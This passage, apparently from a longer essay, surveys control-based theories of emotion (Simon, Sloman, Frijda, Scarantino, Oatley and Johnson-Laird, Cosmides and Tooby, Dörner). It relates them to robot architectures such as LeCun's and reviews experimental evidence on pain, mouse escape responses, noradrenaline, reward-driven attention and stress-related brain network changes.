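Perturbance need not be unpleasant. In his *Commentary on “Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes”*, Dan Lloyd describes trying to write the commentary while his one-year-old daughter practised opening and closing a cabinet door. He thought how terrible it would be to lose a loved one. He felt a pang of love for her, "and further thought about the paper ceased". He took these feelings as an example of what the paper meant by perturbance. *Perturbance* (2017) applies the concept more widely, to worry, obsession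 and the early phase of romantic love.

The main evidence for this account is that it fits what people report. The philosopher Margaret Boden noted that the bereaved people in the 1996 paper often describe their grief more in terms of dispositions and control than pure feeling. (Beaudoin, writing as luccogzest, quotes her commentary in *More about the significance of mental perturbance*.) Her observation supports treating loss of control as part of grief. It gives much less support to H-CogAff or its filter, because a theory with quite different mechanisms could also allow for thoughts that keep returning. Wright and his colleagues did not claim that their architecture was part of the causal structure of the human mind, and called it an early stage in the search for a better one.

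Beaudoin and Sloman later disagreed about what to call these states. Sloman replaced "perturbance" with "tertiary emotion". Beaudoin strongly objects, because he had introduced a technical term to avoid arguments about the word "emotion". He says that emotion researchers now agree that emotions are short episodes, so by their standards a state that lasts for months is not an emotion. Sloman thought many theories imply this without their supporters noticing, and he continued to count grief and jealousy as emotions.

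### A nursery full of robots

To test their ideas about motives, Beaudoin and Sloman designed a simulated nursery. A robot nursemaid has to look after robot babies, which may fall into ditches, run out of battery power, become ill or injure one another. The nursemaid cannot move, so it relies on robot nannies with little intelligence, which report problems and carry out its instructions.

The rules make the problems interact. Babies who spend too long in a crowd start to hit others, and lose the habit only if a nanny isolates them. The infirmary works well only when a nanny is there and it holds no more than three babies. The nannies' batteries run down faster when they are carrying someone, and an ordinary nanny can carry only one baby at a time. If nobody removes a dead baby, the babies nearby are more likely to become ill.

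The nursemaid receives more reports than she can deal with. Suppose she is working out how to get two injured babies to the infirmary when one nanny reports that a third baby is approaching a ditch, and another reports that a fourth baby's battery is half empty. She should interrupt her planning to save the third baby and leave the battery for later. If her filter lets both reports through, she may never finish the first plan, but she will lose the third baby if it blocks both.

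The nursery is a good test of whether a filter helps, because an experimenter could run the same nursery with and without one and count the surviving babies. But when Beaudoin and Sloman published their proposal, Beaudoin was still implementing the model, and they reported no results. Five years later Boden was still looking forward to computer studies that the group had begun. Even a successful nursemaid would have shown that the design can work, but not that people's minds work this way.

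Scheutz and Sloman experimented with much simpler agents that competed in simulated environments. In 2001 they reported that simple affective states such as hunger could control an agent effectively and were likely to evolve in some competitive environments. This kind of hunger is more like one of Simon's drives than like grief, so the experiments provide little evidence for Sloman's account of perturbance.

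### Are emotions by-products?

Sloman thought that intelligent robots could have emotions, but he denied that emotions would make them intelligent. Damasio had observed that certain kinds of frontal lobe damage take away some emotions and leave people unable to manage their lives, and he concluded that intelligence requires emotion. Sloman replied that the damage might have disabled a mechanism for controlling attention that people need both to manage their lives and to have tertiary emotions.

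He compared this with a computer that runs several programs at once and can start "thrashing", spending more time moving data in and out of memory than doing useful work. Damage that limited it to one program at a time would end the thrashing but make the computer much less useful. It doesn't follow that useful computers need a thrashing mechanism. Engineers can reduce thrashing by adding memory and processing power, and Sloman thought people could learn strategies for avoiding emotions, often to their benefit.

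Sloman's reply shows that Damasio's conclusion does not follow from the brain damage, but the conclusion could still be true, since the patients' difficulties fit both explanations. The comparison with thrashing also suits some emotions better than others. Grief at dinner may be a by-product, as thrashing is. But an alarm that makes an animal freeze is serving its function, and Sloman accepted that emotions such as aggression in defence of a nest have an important biological role.

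Even sympathetic readers took his group to be saying the opposite. Boden praised the 1996 paper for its message that emotions, as mechanisms of control and scheduling, are essential to any complex intelligent system. In 2004 Sloman complained that many people had misread his 1981 paper with Croucher in a similar way. He suspected that some of them used "emotion" so broadly that it covered every goal and preference. In that sense intelligence trivially requires emotion, because an agent without preferences has no reason to choose one action over another. LeCun's claim would be trivial in the same way if by "emotion" he meant only that a machine evaluates and anticipates.

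In *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind* (2002), Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck praised Sloman's layers but thought that emotion needed a mechanism of its own. They argued that his architecture might be unworkable unless emotion had a more active role in it. Their main argument was that something has to carry information between layers that work in different ways, and that if emotion does not do this, designers will have to anticipate every conflict between processes and specify a response to each. They also cited evidence that good moods improve problem-solving and learning, an effect that alarms and competition for resources do not explain well.

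The evidence about good moods is a problem for Sloman, whose examples mostly involve disruption. But they are wrong to describe his emergent emotions as having no influence on thought, because a by-product can have large effects. Thrashing slows down every program on the computer, and perturbance by definition tends to disrupt deliberate thought. Sloman denied only that the architecture needs a part whose purpose is to produce such states.

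Alvarado and her colleagues described their own system, Joshua Blue, which has two components for emotion. Its memory is a network of concepts, and activation spreads from each concept to those connected to it. One component manages valence, a value from negative to positive. Each concept has its own valence, and the system as a whole has one too, which works like a mood. Activation flows more easily to concepts that match the mood, so a system in a bad mood would tend to recall bad experiences. The other manages arousal, which makes concepts more likely to become active enough to count as conscious, and narrows or widens attention.

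Valence resembles LeCun's energy with the sign reversed, but in Joshua Blue it changes what the system remembers as well as what it prefers. Arousal has no obvious counterpart in LeCun's cost module. The report gives the designers' expectations for Joshua Blue but no test results, so it does not show that a separate emotion mechanism works better than Sloman's arrangement. The designers also expected Sloman's secondary and tertiary emotions to emerge from the system's experience without being built in, so they disagreed with him mainly about the simplest level of emotion, for which he already had a component, the alarm.

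## What do action readiness and reconfiguration add to interruption?

Suppose an interrupt stops the robot's delivery as soon as the robot detects the fire. The robot has now met both of Simon's requirements, but it is standing near the flames with its cameras still pointed at the door numbers and its planner still set up to find short routes to an office. Several later theorists thought the most important part of an emotion comes after the interruption. On their accounts, a frightened agent is ready to escape, and the interruption is only how it gets into that state.

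### Readiness to change a relation

The psychologist Nico Frijda traced his version of this idea to an informal study he ran as a student in Amsterdam around 1948. He filmed a fellow student's face while he gave her nylon stockings or fresh strawberries, or set off a firecracker, and asked other people to describe what they saw. As he told the philosopher Andrea Scarantino in an interview, *Nico Frijda* (2014), they hardly ever named emotions and instead described her as, for example, pulling back or interested in something. Frijda concluded that a face mainly shows how someone is relating to an object or event, and he later called the state behind such behaviour "action readiness".

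*Impulsive action* (Frijda, Ridderinkhof and Rietveld, 2014) describes how action readiness arises. A person perceives, remembers or imagines an event and appraises, usually within a fraction of a second, what it might do to them and what they could do about it. If the event affects something they care about, they become motivated to change their relation to it, such as by getting further away from a dog. This motive takes the form of action readiness, in which the brain and body begin to activate skills that could serve the aim. An action follows if the situation offers a suitable one.

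LeCun's cost module would do part of the appraisal, since it measures how harmful an event is. In Frijda's sequence, appraisal is an early step, and the agent still has to get ready to act.

Action readiness has a definite aim, but different actions can serve it. An angry person may kick, shout insults or turn their back, because each can hurt or intimidate an opponent. A frightened person may run, hide behind a barrier or throw an obstacle in front of the threat. Sometimes the readiness produces only a slight backward tilt of the head, or thoughts that nobody else can observe.

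Frijda's second requirement was control precedence. In his 1986 book, quoted in Scarantino's *The Motivational Theory of Emotions*, he wrote that action tendencies "clamor for attention and for execution". They tend to interrupt other activities, take over the processing of information and persist when interrupted. Frijda and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps reproaching an opponent after the opponent has apologised.

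Simon also discussed resuming the task that an emotion had interrupted, but Frijda was concerned with whether the agent resumes the emotional action. Suppose the robot backs away from the fire and finds a closed door behind it. If its fear were only an interrupt, the robot might go back to the delivery it had suspended, whereas fear with control precedence would make it look for another way out.

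Frijda and colleagues' evidence for control precedence includes people's ratings of their own past emotions. The higher people rated an incident on features like persistence and urgency, the more intense they said the emotion had been. This fits the theory, but people who remember an emotion as intense may also tend to remember it as persistent, so the ratings do not show that one produced the other.

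Frijda told Scarantino that "emotion" has no agreed definition and refers to a pattern of several components. He considered action tendencies only one of these components, but the one with the most direct consequences.

### Two men and a tiger

In his motivational theory, Scarantino defines an emotion as an action control system that prioritises one goal over others and has the function of achieving that goal in a certain kind of situation. Fear's function is to achieve safety when there is danger, and anger's is to remove an obstruction when someone has given offence.

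He divides control precedence into two parts. "Precedence" covers interrupting other processes, holding attention and persisting. "Preparation" covers getting the body ready and waiting for a chance to act. Both come in degrees. A charging tiger produces a lot of both, and an audience before a talk produces less. At some point it is indeterminate whether a state has enough of them to be an emotion.

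He imagines two men called Matt to show that beliefs and desires cannot do this. Both visit a circus after hours and discover that a tiger has escaped. Both believe that the tiger is dangerous, want to get away from it and start to run. Twin Matt is a marine whose training keeps him from becoming afraid. He remembers where the exit is and picks up a small child on the way. When he finds the door locked, he recalls from a documentary that standing still is best, and he does so.

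Regular Matt works in a bank. He forgets where the nearest exit is, mistakes a shadow for a second tiger, and tramples a child. He has seen a documentary with the same advice to stand still, but he can't bring himself to follow it, so he climbs a small tree within the tiger's reach.

The men began with the same beliefs and desires, yet only Regular Matt acted emotionally. Scarantino attributes this to a prioritised tendency to avoid the tiger, which had taken over Regular Matt's attention, memory and body. He argues that a stronger desire to escape can't explain the difference, because a desire's strength depends on which competing desires it can override, and in both men the desire to escape overrode all the others.

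The example also counts against LeCun's account of fear. Both men could assign the same high cost to being near the tiger. Raising that cost would give them more reason to find the exit, but it would not by itself make either man forget where the exit was. LeCun could reply that Twin Matt is afraid and merely copes well. Scarantino cannot use the story to rule this out, because he stipulates that Twin Matt feels no fear. But the story does show that expecting harm is different from being in the state that made Regular Matt run past the exit.

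In Scarantino's account, an emotion sets a general aim, but the agent still reasons about how to pursue it and whether doing so is compatible with their other goals. He calls this reasoning rational control. A person frightened by a tiger may therefore run, shut a door or make a phone call. But they will not usually take a calming pill and stay beside the tiger, because the aim of fear is to be safe, and the pill would only remove the fear.

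Rational control can also delay an action. An employee whose boss insults them at a meeting may decide to wait until the next day to write a letter of complaint. Scarantino counts writing the letter as an emotional action if some of the anger is still active at that point, even if overnight it led only to fantasies of revenge.

Joy and sadness are harder to fit into his theory. He says that joy aims at engaging with the world in general, and sadness at not engaging with it. These aims are so broad that it is hard to say what behaviour would count against them, so the theory is less convincing for joy and sadness than for fear and anger.

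### Is readiness too easy to achieve?

Hyvärinen, who follows Simon in defining emotions by their power to interrupt, objects that action readiness is too weak a criterion for emotion, because even a simple reinforcement learning system with a neural network can trigger it. If readiness were enough, it would be difficult to see what was special about emotions.

A theory of emotion based on action readiness alone faces a good objection, because readiness can occur without emotion. When LeCun's robot runs in Mode-1, the sight of a corner may prepare it to turn its wheels, but few people would call that an emotion. Scarantino points out that people have many action tendencies unrelated to emotion, such as scratching their heads when thinking hard. But Frijda also required control precedence, and these tendencies do not take over a person's attention or survive repeated obstacles.

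A simple learner computes an action from its current state, then another from the next state. It may have no extended task to interrupt, and its aims may not compete for limited attention. If it keeps moving away from a flame, that may be only because each new state produces another step back. An agent with control precedence keeps the aim of escaping as its surroundings change, and prioritizes it over other aims.

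The simplest learners, which associate particular situations with particular actions, also lack the flexibility of emotional action. Frijda and colleagues describe a rioter who sees a bicycle and throws it at a police van. The rioter need not have learned to throw bicycles, because anger supplies the aim of attacking and the bicycle offers a way to do it. Flexibility alone would not answer Hyvärinen, however, because a more capable learner can pursue one goal by many routes, as LeCun's planner routinely does. The theory requires an aim that dominates the others and narrows the agent's options but leaves it some choice of means.

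This reply is consistent with much of Hyvärinen's view, since control precedence includes the power to interrupt. The remaining disagreement is whether that power is enough to distinguish emotion, or whether the agent must also have an aim that persists after the interruption.

Frijda thought reflexes were emotional only in a loose sense. Scarantino counts a reflex as emotional if it shares its aim with one of these prioritised tendencies. The knee reflex doesn't qualify, but jumping back from a looming object does, because it aims at safety, as fear does. By this rule, the robot's learned jerk away from a flame could count as fear only if the robot also had prioritised tendencies to seek safety.

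### A signal without content

If emotion changes the state of a whole mind, something has to spread the change to the mind's parts. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions* (1987), the psychologists Oatley and Johnson-Laird proposed that a special kind of signal does this. They built on Simon's theory and described the mind as a hierarchy of partly independent processors, each with its own goal.

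In their theory, these processors communicate with two kinds of signal. Propositional signals have an internal structure that carries meaning, such as an instruction to run a procedure. Emotion signals have no such content and work more like hormones. They spread through the whole system, switching some processors on and others off, which puts the system into one of a few modes. This can happen quickly because no central process has to interpret a message and work out what each part should do.

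Suppose someone is watching television alone in the house and hears a door open. The fright interrupts their activity, prepares them to escape or respond, and then keeps them wary for a while. The emotional signal carries no information about doors or burglars, so the person relies on ordinary thought to work out what they are afraid of. People can also feel an unpleasant emotion without being able to attach any meaning to it.

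For Oatley and Johnson-Laird, an emotion mode replaces one priority with another and maintains the new one until the agent satisfies or abandons it. They objected to tying emotion too closely to interruption, because emotional episodes and moods can continue long after the event that started them.

They suggested that the system changes mode at certain "junctures" in its plans, and they listed five. A juncture typically occurs when the system's evaluation of a plan's likely success changes.

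| Emotion | What happens to the plan | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | The agent is achieving its subgoals | Continues, changing the plan where necessary |
| Sadness | A major plan fails, or the agent loses an active goal | Does nothing, or looks for a new plan |
| Anxiety | Something threatens the agent's self-preservation | Stops, watches its surroundings closely or escapes |
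| Anger | Something frustrates an active plan | Tries harder or attacks |
| Disgust | Something violates a goal concerning taste | Rejects the substance or withdraws |

Happiness is easier to explain as a mode than as an interrupt, because a happy agent carries on with what it was doing. In this mode, the system treats mistakes as local difficulties and repairs the plan without abandoning it. Oatley and Johnson-Laird compare an experienced programmer, who finds a bug and patches it, with a novice whose computer is waiting for an input. The novice may not know what has gone wrong or whether the next action will cause further damage. A small setback can then stop the work and lead to anxiety or anger.

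Each mode makes a few actions available without dictating one of them. A frightened mammal, for example, can choose between freezing, fleeing and fighting, whereas in an insect a simple cue triggers a fixed pattern of action. One speculation is that fear evolved in animals that had several means of escape.

Besides a critic that predicts future costs, the proposal requires a process that registers important changes in the prediction and signals the other modules. Oatley and Johnson-Laird did not build such a system, and wrote that researchers would need to simulate it before they could fully specify how it worked. They also treated the number of modes as provisional. They chose these five modes because these had the strongest evidence of being universal, and one of their main criteria was whether people in different cultures recognise the facial expression.

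### What fear retunes

The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions*, describe the mind as many programs that evolved to solve different problems. Programs that work well separately can interfere with one another. If a lion approaches at night, for example, a program for sleeping could block one for escaping. Escape may also require several changes at once, such as a faster heartbeat and sharper hearing. Cosmides and Tooby define an emotion as a superordinate program that coordinates the others by activating some, deactivating others and adjusting the settings of the rest.

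Each emotion program has a detector for a type of situation that people's ancestors faced repeatedly. In the main example, someone alone at night perceives signs that a person or animal may be stalking them, and ten kinds of change follow.

The person hears creaks and rustling that they would normally ignore, and needs less evidence to respond to them as a threat. Safety becomes far more important, while hunger, thirst and pain recede. The person looks for new information, such as where their baby is or who could protect them. They begin to classify places as dangerous or safe, so a cupboard may stand out as a hiding place. They try to remember things like where they once climbed a tree.

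Communication changes as well, and the person may cry out or be unable to speak. Specialised inference helps them judge whether a lion has seen them or has eaten recently. They also become ready to learn from an attack, sometimes with effects that last for life. Blood leaves the digestive system, and the heart may speed up to prepare them for flight or slow down to help them keep still. They become more likely to hide, flee, defend themselves or freeze.

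Hyvärinen's rule for alarms shows why it can be sensible to need less evidence. Suppose the alarm should sound when the chance of danger is above 1 per cent, and a rustle is ten times as likely if there is a stalker as if there is none. By day, the chance of a stalker before the rustle might be 1 in 10,000. The rustle raises it to about 0.1 per cent, which is too low for an alarm. At night, the chance might start at 1 in 500, and the same rustle raises it to about 2 per cent, so the person should respond.

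Cosmides and Tooby expect an emotion only for situations that recurred among human ancestors and had recognisable signs and a reliable structure. Mistakes in those situations must also have been harmful, and responding must have required coordination between programs. If the programs could run independently without conflict, Cosmides and Tooby expect an emotionally neutral state of mind. Their theory allows many more emotions than Oatley and Johnson-Laird's five modes. It includes a separate program for sexual jealousy, and the everyday word "fear" may cover several programs.

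They hold that emotions evolved to coordinate the mind, whereas Sloman saw states such as grief as by-products. They expected this coordination to be well designed, partly because evolved systems outperformed the best machines at tasks like recognising objects. That comparison has become much less persuasive since 2000.

One could also accept all ten changes without accepting a superordinate program. Hearing, memory and digestion might each respond separately to signs of a lion. Cosmides and Tooby argue that independent responses would interfere with one another, so natural selection would favor a coordinator. But direct connections between the parts could provide some of the coordination, so the list of changes does not establish that one program controls them all.

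### A few settings for the whole system

In the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's PSI theory, a few settings produce widespread changes. In *Das Leben von Ψ* ("The Life of Psi"), Dörner, Schaub and Detje apply the theory to Psi, a simulated steam engine on an island. Psi needs water and fuel, and it also needs to avoid damage, to understand what will happen (certainty) and to be able to deal with it (competence).

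These needs compete for control of its actions. A selector chooses the one with the greatest motive strength, which in the simplest case is

motive strength = strength of need × expected chance of success

In an example with invented numbers, a thirst of strength 8 and a 50 per cent chance of finding water multiply to 4. A need for fuel of strength 6 and a 90 per cent chance of finding it multiply to 5.4, so Psi looks for fuel first.

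This calculation evaluates Psi's options, but PSI theory places emotion largely in the settings, called modulators, that control how Psi perceives, remembers and plans. In *MicroPsi*, a presentation on a later system based on the theory, Bach (2015) names four of them. Arousal is general readiness for action. Resolution is the level of detail at which the agent perceives and thinks. The selection threshold determines how easily another motive can replace the current one, and the securing rate determines how often the agent checks its surroundings.

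Dörner and Starker use anger as an example in *Should successful agents have Emotions?* A sudden fall in the agent's competence increases its arousal and reduces its resolution. The agent then recalls only some of its possible actions, makes a rough plan and acts quickly and riskily. As in Sloman's architecture, no part of PSI is specifically for anger. But perturbance requires an unwanted motive that keeps returning, while PSI's arousal and resolution settings change how the agent thinks even without one.

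Such changes can also do harm. In the opening episode of *Das Leben von Ψ*, a thirsty Psi cannot work out how to reach a place with water. Pressed by thirst, it thinks less and stops looking to either side, and it wanders into falling stones at a place it had learned to avoid.

To test whether the changes help overall, Dörner and Starker compared 20 simulated agents with the same 20 agents when their arousal and resolution stayed at a medium level. The agents had to keep a robot supplied and undamaged on the island while collecting nuggets. Those with variable settings broke down significantly less often and collected many more nuggets. They also handled objects successfully more often, but visited fewer places.

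Adjusting the two settings worked better on this island than holding both at a medium level. Dörner and Starker did not report trying other fixed levels, which might have reduced the gap. The adjustable agents' behaviour also correlated strongly (0.88) with that of 20 people who played the same game. This supports PSI as a model of how people approach the task, but it does not show that people's emotions consist of these settings.

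The experiment left the selection threshold alone, though this setting has the most to do with persistence. A simple version of it would let motive j replace the current motive i only if

Mⱼ > Mᵢ + σ

where M is motive strength and σ is the threshold. Suppose a robot's motive to recharge has a strength of 50 and its motive to deliver a parcel has a strength of 48. It starts charging, and a minute later the first motive has fallen to 47. With no threshold, it leaves to deliver the parcel, uses some power and soon turns back. With a threshold of 20, it goes on charging until the motive to recharge falls below 28.

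In *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection*, Bryson calls this kind of switching between goals "dithering". She argues that animals avoid it partly through the chemical states underlying emotions and drives, which last longer than the electrical signals that control the details of action. Oatley and Johnson-Laird had similarly suggested that chemical signals might sustain an emotion mode after a faster signal started it.

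A selection threshold protects whichever motive is in control. Once the robot is retreating from the fire, a high threshold keeps it from returning to its delivery too soon. But a high threshold before the retreat would have kept it delivering the parcel, so the robot also needs a way for urgent events to overcome or lower the threshold.

### The six control roles

Between them, the control theories give emotion six roles. The list is a synthesis, and no single theorist states all six.

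1. Noticing is checking for events that matter to the agent while it continues with another task. Simon requires a noticing program, and Cosmides and Tooby require situation detectors.
2. Pre-emption is suspending or abandoning the current task before the agent has finished it. Simon and Hyvärinen require this, and Frijda includes it in control precedence.
3. Attention capture is taking over the agent's limited capacity for deliberate thought. Sloman's theory of motives requires it, as does Frijda's control precedence.
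4. Reconfiguration is changing many parts of the agent together to suit a new task. Oatley and Johnson-Laird require it in their modes, Cosmides and Tooby in their superordinate programs and Dörner in his modulators.
5. Persistence is keeping the new aim active despite interruptions and obstacles, until the agent achieves it or gives it up. Frijda and colleagues require this, and Oatley and Johnson-Laird require a mode to maintain its priority.
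6. Resistance to deliberate veto is the tendency of the state to continue when the agent decides against it. Beaudoin and Sloman make this part of perturbance, and Scarantino uses it to explain why Regular Matt cannot stand still.

An agent could perform some of these roles without the others. The robot that stopped in front of the fire had detected the danger and interrupted its delivery, but it had not reconfigured itself for escape. A robot could also prepare to escape and then stop trying when it reached the first closed door.

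Researchers agree least about resistance to veto. Scarantino accepts that rational control can extinguish an emotional tendency, as when an employee gives up on revenge because a career matters more. Frijda and colleagues think that much of this control comes from other emotions. Fear of retaliation can hold back anger, and someone who wants a drink may refrain because they dread losing their self-respect. Both accounts allow an emotion to give way, so resistance to veto requires only that deciding to end an emotion is not always enough to end it.

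## Do emotions in people and animals interrupt and reconfigure?

Many experiments show that pain and sudden threats interrupt people and animals. The evidence for reconfiguration is more mixed. Stress changes how brain regions work together, but recent experiments have given little support to the claim that it makes people act from habit. An unpleasant state can outlast its cause, but this only indirectly supports Frijda's idea that an emotion's aim persists despite obstacles. There is even less evidence that emotions resist a decision to end them. None of these findings shows that interruption is part of an emotion rather than one of its causes or effects.

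### How pain breaks into a task

In 1999, Eccleston and Crombez described an "interruptive function of pain". *The impact of pain on memory* explains their idea that pain captures attention and overrides other mental processes so that a person can respond in time, for example by moving away from danger. This is close to Simon's account of interrupts that begin in the body.

Experimenters usually test the idea by giving people a mental task with and without painful stimulation. *Pain, decisions, and actions* mentions the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word while trying to ignore what the word says. They tend to be slower or less accurate when in pain. Patients with chronic pain show similar interference, which continues even though there is no longer a danger to escape.

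Pain disrupts some kinds of thinking more than others. In *The Disruptive Effects of Pain on Complex Cognitive Performance and Executive Control*, Moore and colleagues examined seven types of attention and found that painful heat affected three: switching between tasks, attending to two things at once, and attention span. These all seem to need executive control. We would expect this from Sloman's theory, because in his architecture motives compete for deliberate thought.

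*Phasic and Tonic Pain Differentially Impact the Interruptive Function of Pain* lists several factors that affect how much a pain interrupts: its intensity, novelty, predictability and perceived threat, and the difficulty of the task. It also cites evidence that the effect is specific to pain and does not come only from unpleasantness. If so, two equally unpleasant stimuli could interrupt a task to different degrees, and a single number for discomfort, like the output of LeCun's cost module, would not be enough to predict how strongly each one interrupts.

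These experiments are good evidence that pain captures attention, but weaker evidence for pre-emption, because people who name colours more slowly have not stopped doing the task. Pain and the task may be sharing a limited capacity, which is how *Pain, decisions, and actions* interprets several brain-imaging results. It adds that a person's goals can partly protect a task from pain, much as a high threshold in Sloman's filter would. Hyvärinen and many others also do not count pain as an emotion, so one can't assume that fear works the same way.

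### Mice under a dark disc

Pre-emption is much easier to see in a mouse that thinks a hawk is diving at it. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put mice in a box with a screen for a ceiling and a nest in one corner. After ten minutes, when a mouse was exploring the middle of the box, a black disc appeared above it. The disc grew from 2 to 20 degrees of the mouse's visual field in a quarter of a second and stayed that size for another quarter of a second. This sequence played 15 times in all.

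Ten mice saw only this display. Most ran for the nest, and the others froze, often until the display ended. Three of the ten started running within 250 milliseconds, before the disc had reached its full size. The mice also largely stopped rearing on their hind legs to explore. They had never seen the disc before, so they could not have learned to fear it.

Another 30 mice saw variations, and none fled within a second from a white disc that grew, a white disc that shrank, a dark disc that dimmed without growing, or a black disc that grew ten times more slowly. The mouse's brain seems to contain something very like Sloman's alarm, and it makes the mistakes he predicted, since a computer screen can set it off.

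The same alarm can also lead to different actions. *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* describes a later experiment with 58 mice, in which some fled and then froze and others froze at once. Yilmaz and Meister found that the mice they kept at Harvard always fled, while some of those at Caltech froze, and they suspected that housing had affected the animals' internal state. One would expect this variation if the disc put a mouse into a defensive mode with a few available actions, as Oatley and Johnson-Laird proposed.

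The experiment is strong evidence for noticing and pre-emption, but it doesn't show that the mouse is afraid when it starts to run. Yilmaz and Meister say the response can be viewed as a reflex, and *The neural circuits of innate fear* infers from its speed that the brain does little central processing first, so the run may begin before any emotion does.

### Surprise as an interrupt

One candidate for the signal that carries an interrupt through the brain is noradrenaline, a chemical that comes mostly from a small structure called the locus coeruleus. Dayan and Yu proposed in 2006 that a short burst of noradrenaline works as a neural interrupt. In their model, as *Phasic norepinephrine is a neural interrupt signal for unexpected events* (2019) summarises it, the brain keeps checking events against its predictions. When an event departs far enough from them, the brain's current model of the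 situation has probably failed. The burst interrupts processing based on that model and starts an update. (Norepinephrine is another name for noradrenaline.)

The interrupt in this model depends on surprise, which is different from cost. A patient who watches a nurse bring a needle towards their arm expects the pain, so its cost is high but the surprise is low. If someone drops a tray in the next room, the noise is surprising but has no cost for the patient. People react to both events, but an interrupt triggered only by high cost would miss the tray, and one triggered only by surprise might miss the needle. Dayan and Yu's signal can therefore supply only some of the interrupts that Simon had in mind.

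The 2019 study tested the model with rapid sequences of tones. Some sequences abruptly broke a pattern, while in others a regular pattern emerged. The experimenters measured pupil size as an indirect sign of noradrenaline and concluded that noradrenaline acts as an interrupt signal for unexpected events. In 2022, MIT News reported similar evidence from mice that the locus coeruleus encodes unexpected events and that noradrenaline helps the brain learn from surprising outcomes.

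This work supports the idea of a fast signal that reaches much of the brain. But a broken pattern of tones is hardly frightening, so if it can trigger the interrupt, the interrupt can occur without an emotion. Simon's theory had the same difficulty with the learning program EPAM.

### A colour that once earned money

An object can also come to draw a person's attention because of what they have learned about its value. In *Value-driven attentional capture*, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) first had 26 people search for a red or green target on a screen and report the direction of a line inside it. For half of them, a correct answer usually earned five cents if the target was red and one cent if it was green. For the other half, it was the reverse. Nobody told them the rule, but they had 1,008 trials to learn it.

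People then had to find the one item with a different shape. They could no longer earn money, and the experimenters told them to ignore colour. The target was never red or green, but on half the trials one of the other items was.

| Training | People tested | No red or green item | Low-value colour | High-value colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,008 trials | 26 | 665 ms | 673 ms | 681 ms |
| 240 trials, with the rewards doubled | 24 | 667 ms | 675 ms | 682 ms |
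| The same 240 trials, 4 to 21 days earlier | 19 | 614 ms | 624 ms | 630 ms |

The high-value colour slowed people by about 16 milliseconds, and still did so days later. People were also 66 milliseconds slower when a target appeared where a high-value item had just been, which suggests that their attention had gone there and then left. Ten other people did the long training for a flat fee, with no reward after each trial, and the colours did not slow them afterwards.

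This finding suggests that value and control of attention are not wholly separate. In people, learned value can evidently come to direct attention, and LeCun's critic also learns the value of things from experience. But the brain must have some connection through which value affects attention, and the experiment does not show that a system with learned values would have one automatically. The capture of attention also does not amount to an emotion. Few would say that a person has feelings about a green circle because it used to be worth five cents, and people in the experiment made no more errors than usual and did not abandon the search.

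The experiment is also modest evidence for resistance to veto, because people had decided, or at least agreed, to ignore colour and could not fully do so. Those with a smaller visual working memory found it harder. But a circle slowed people by only 16 milliseconds, which is far milder than the widow's inability to stop thinking about her husband.

Le Pelley, Pearson, Griffiths and Beesley objected that the training had made people select the valuable colour repeatedly, so they might have kept selecting it from practice. *Distractors associated with reward break through the focus of attention* describes their solution, in which a distractor's colour showed how much money was available, but people had to respond quickly to a different item, so looking at the distractor never helped. Anderson (2021) cites this work among the evidence that pairing something with reward draws involuntary attention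 to it, and he says the same of pairing it with unpleasant outcomes. He also accepts that repeated selection has an effect of its own. *Visual attention*, a 2026 review, lists value-driven priority among the field's continuing debates.

Anderson and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which faces or words that had earned rewards did not distract people later, and they suspect that simple features like colour distract people more effectively. An irrelevant item can also capture attention because it resembles what a person is looking for. If an experimenter asks people to watch for spiders, for example, a spider in the wrong place may distract them only because of that instruction. To show that threat itself captures attention, an experiment has to make the threat useless for the task, as Anderson and colleagues did with colour.

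### Stress and the brain's networks

If an emotion reconfigures the whole mind, many parts of the brain should change together. In *Stress-Related Noradrenergic Activity Prompts Large-Scale Neural Network Reconfiguration* (2011), Hermans, van Marle and colleagues exposed people to a frightening stressor and measured how their brain regions interacted. Activity became more closely linked across regions that control the body's stress response and redirect attention. The increase was greater in people with a stronger stress response.

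The experimenters also gave some participants a drug that blocks one type of receptor for noradrenaline, and others a drug that stops the body from making cortisol, a stress hormone. Only the first drug reduced the change in the network. In *Sudden stress shifts human brain into survival mode* (Medical Xpress, 2011), Hermans explained that cortisol rises too slowly to start the response, whereas the locus coeruleus releases noradrenaline directly into the brain.

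Because the drug altered the outcome, this is better evidence than a correlation. It suggests that the brain uses a widespread signal much like the one Oatley and Johnson-Laird proposed.

Noradrenaline alone may not be enough to reconfigure the brain, though. In *No changes in triple network engagement following (combined) noradrenergic and glucocorticoid stimulation*, Lipka, Rosada and colleagues (2023) stimulated the noradrenaline and cortisol systems in healthy men and found no change in the engagement of three large brain networks. One of these, the salience network, responds to things that matter to the person, and another supports executive control. The experiment differed from Hermans and colleagues' in several ways, so it does not refute their findings. Perhaps noradrenaline reconfigures the brain only when there is also something to fear.

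*Dynamic Shifts in Large-Scale Brain Network Balance As a Function of Arousal* reports that the salience and executive networks worked together most closely at moderate arousal, rather than at high arousal. It attributes this to the salience network no longer being able to engage the executive network under acute stress. That might help explain why Scarantino's Regular Matt, faced with the tiger, could not follow the advice from the documentary.

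Recent work also found that the pattern changes with experience. Durieux, Bourdy and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical activity in male rats during repeated stress, in regions including the amygdala and hippocampus (*Adaptation to Stress Switches Stress-Evoked Network Disconnection to a New Forebrain Network*). Stress at first disconnected these regions, whereas Hermans and colleagues had found closer links in people. A new network state appeared as the rats adapted. The 2026 review *How the Acute Psychosocial Stress Response Ends* accepts that acute stress reorganises large networks but calls the converging evidence about recovery preliminary.

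We can therefore be fairly confident that stress changes many parts of the brain at once. There is much less evidence that each emotion has its own configuration, suited to its task. Cosmides and Tooby predicted that a person who fears a stalker will remember hiding places and forget about hunger. Measuring how closely brain regions are linked cannot confirm such a specific prediction.

### Do stressed people act from habit?

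A change in behaviour would be stronger evidence. Stress may switch people from planning, which LeCun calls Mode-2, to learned responses, which he calls Mode-1. Schwabe and Wolf (2009) seemed to find such a switch in *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans*.

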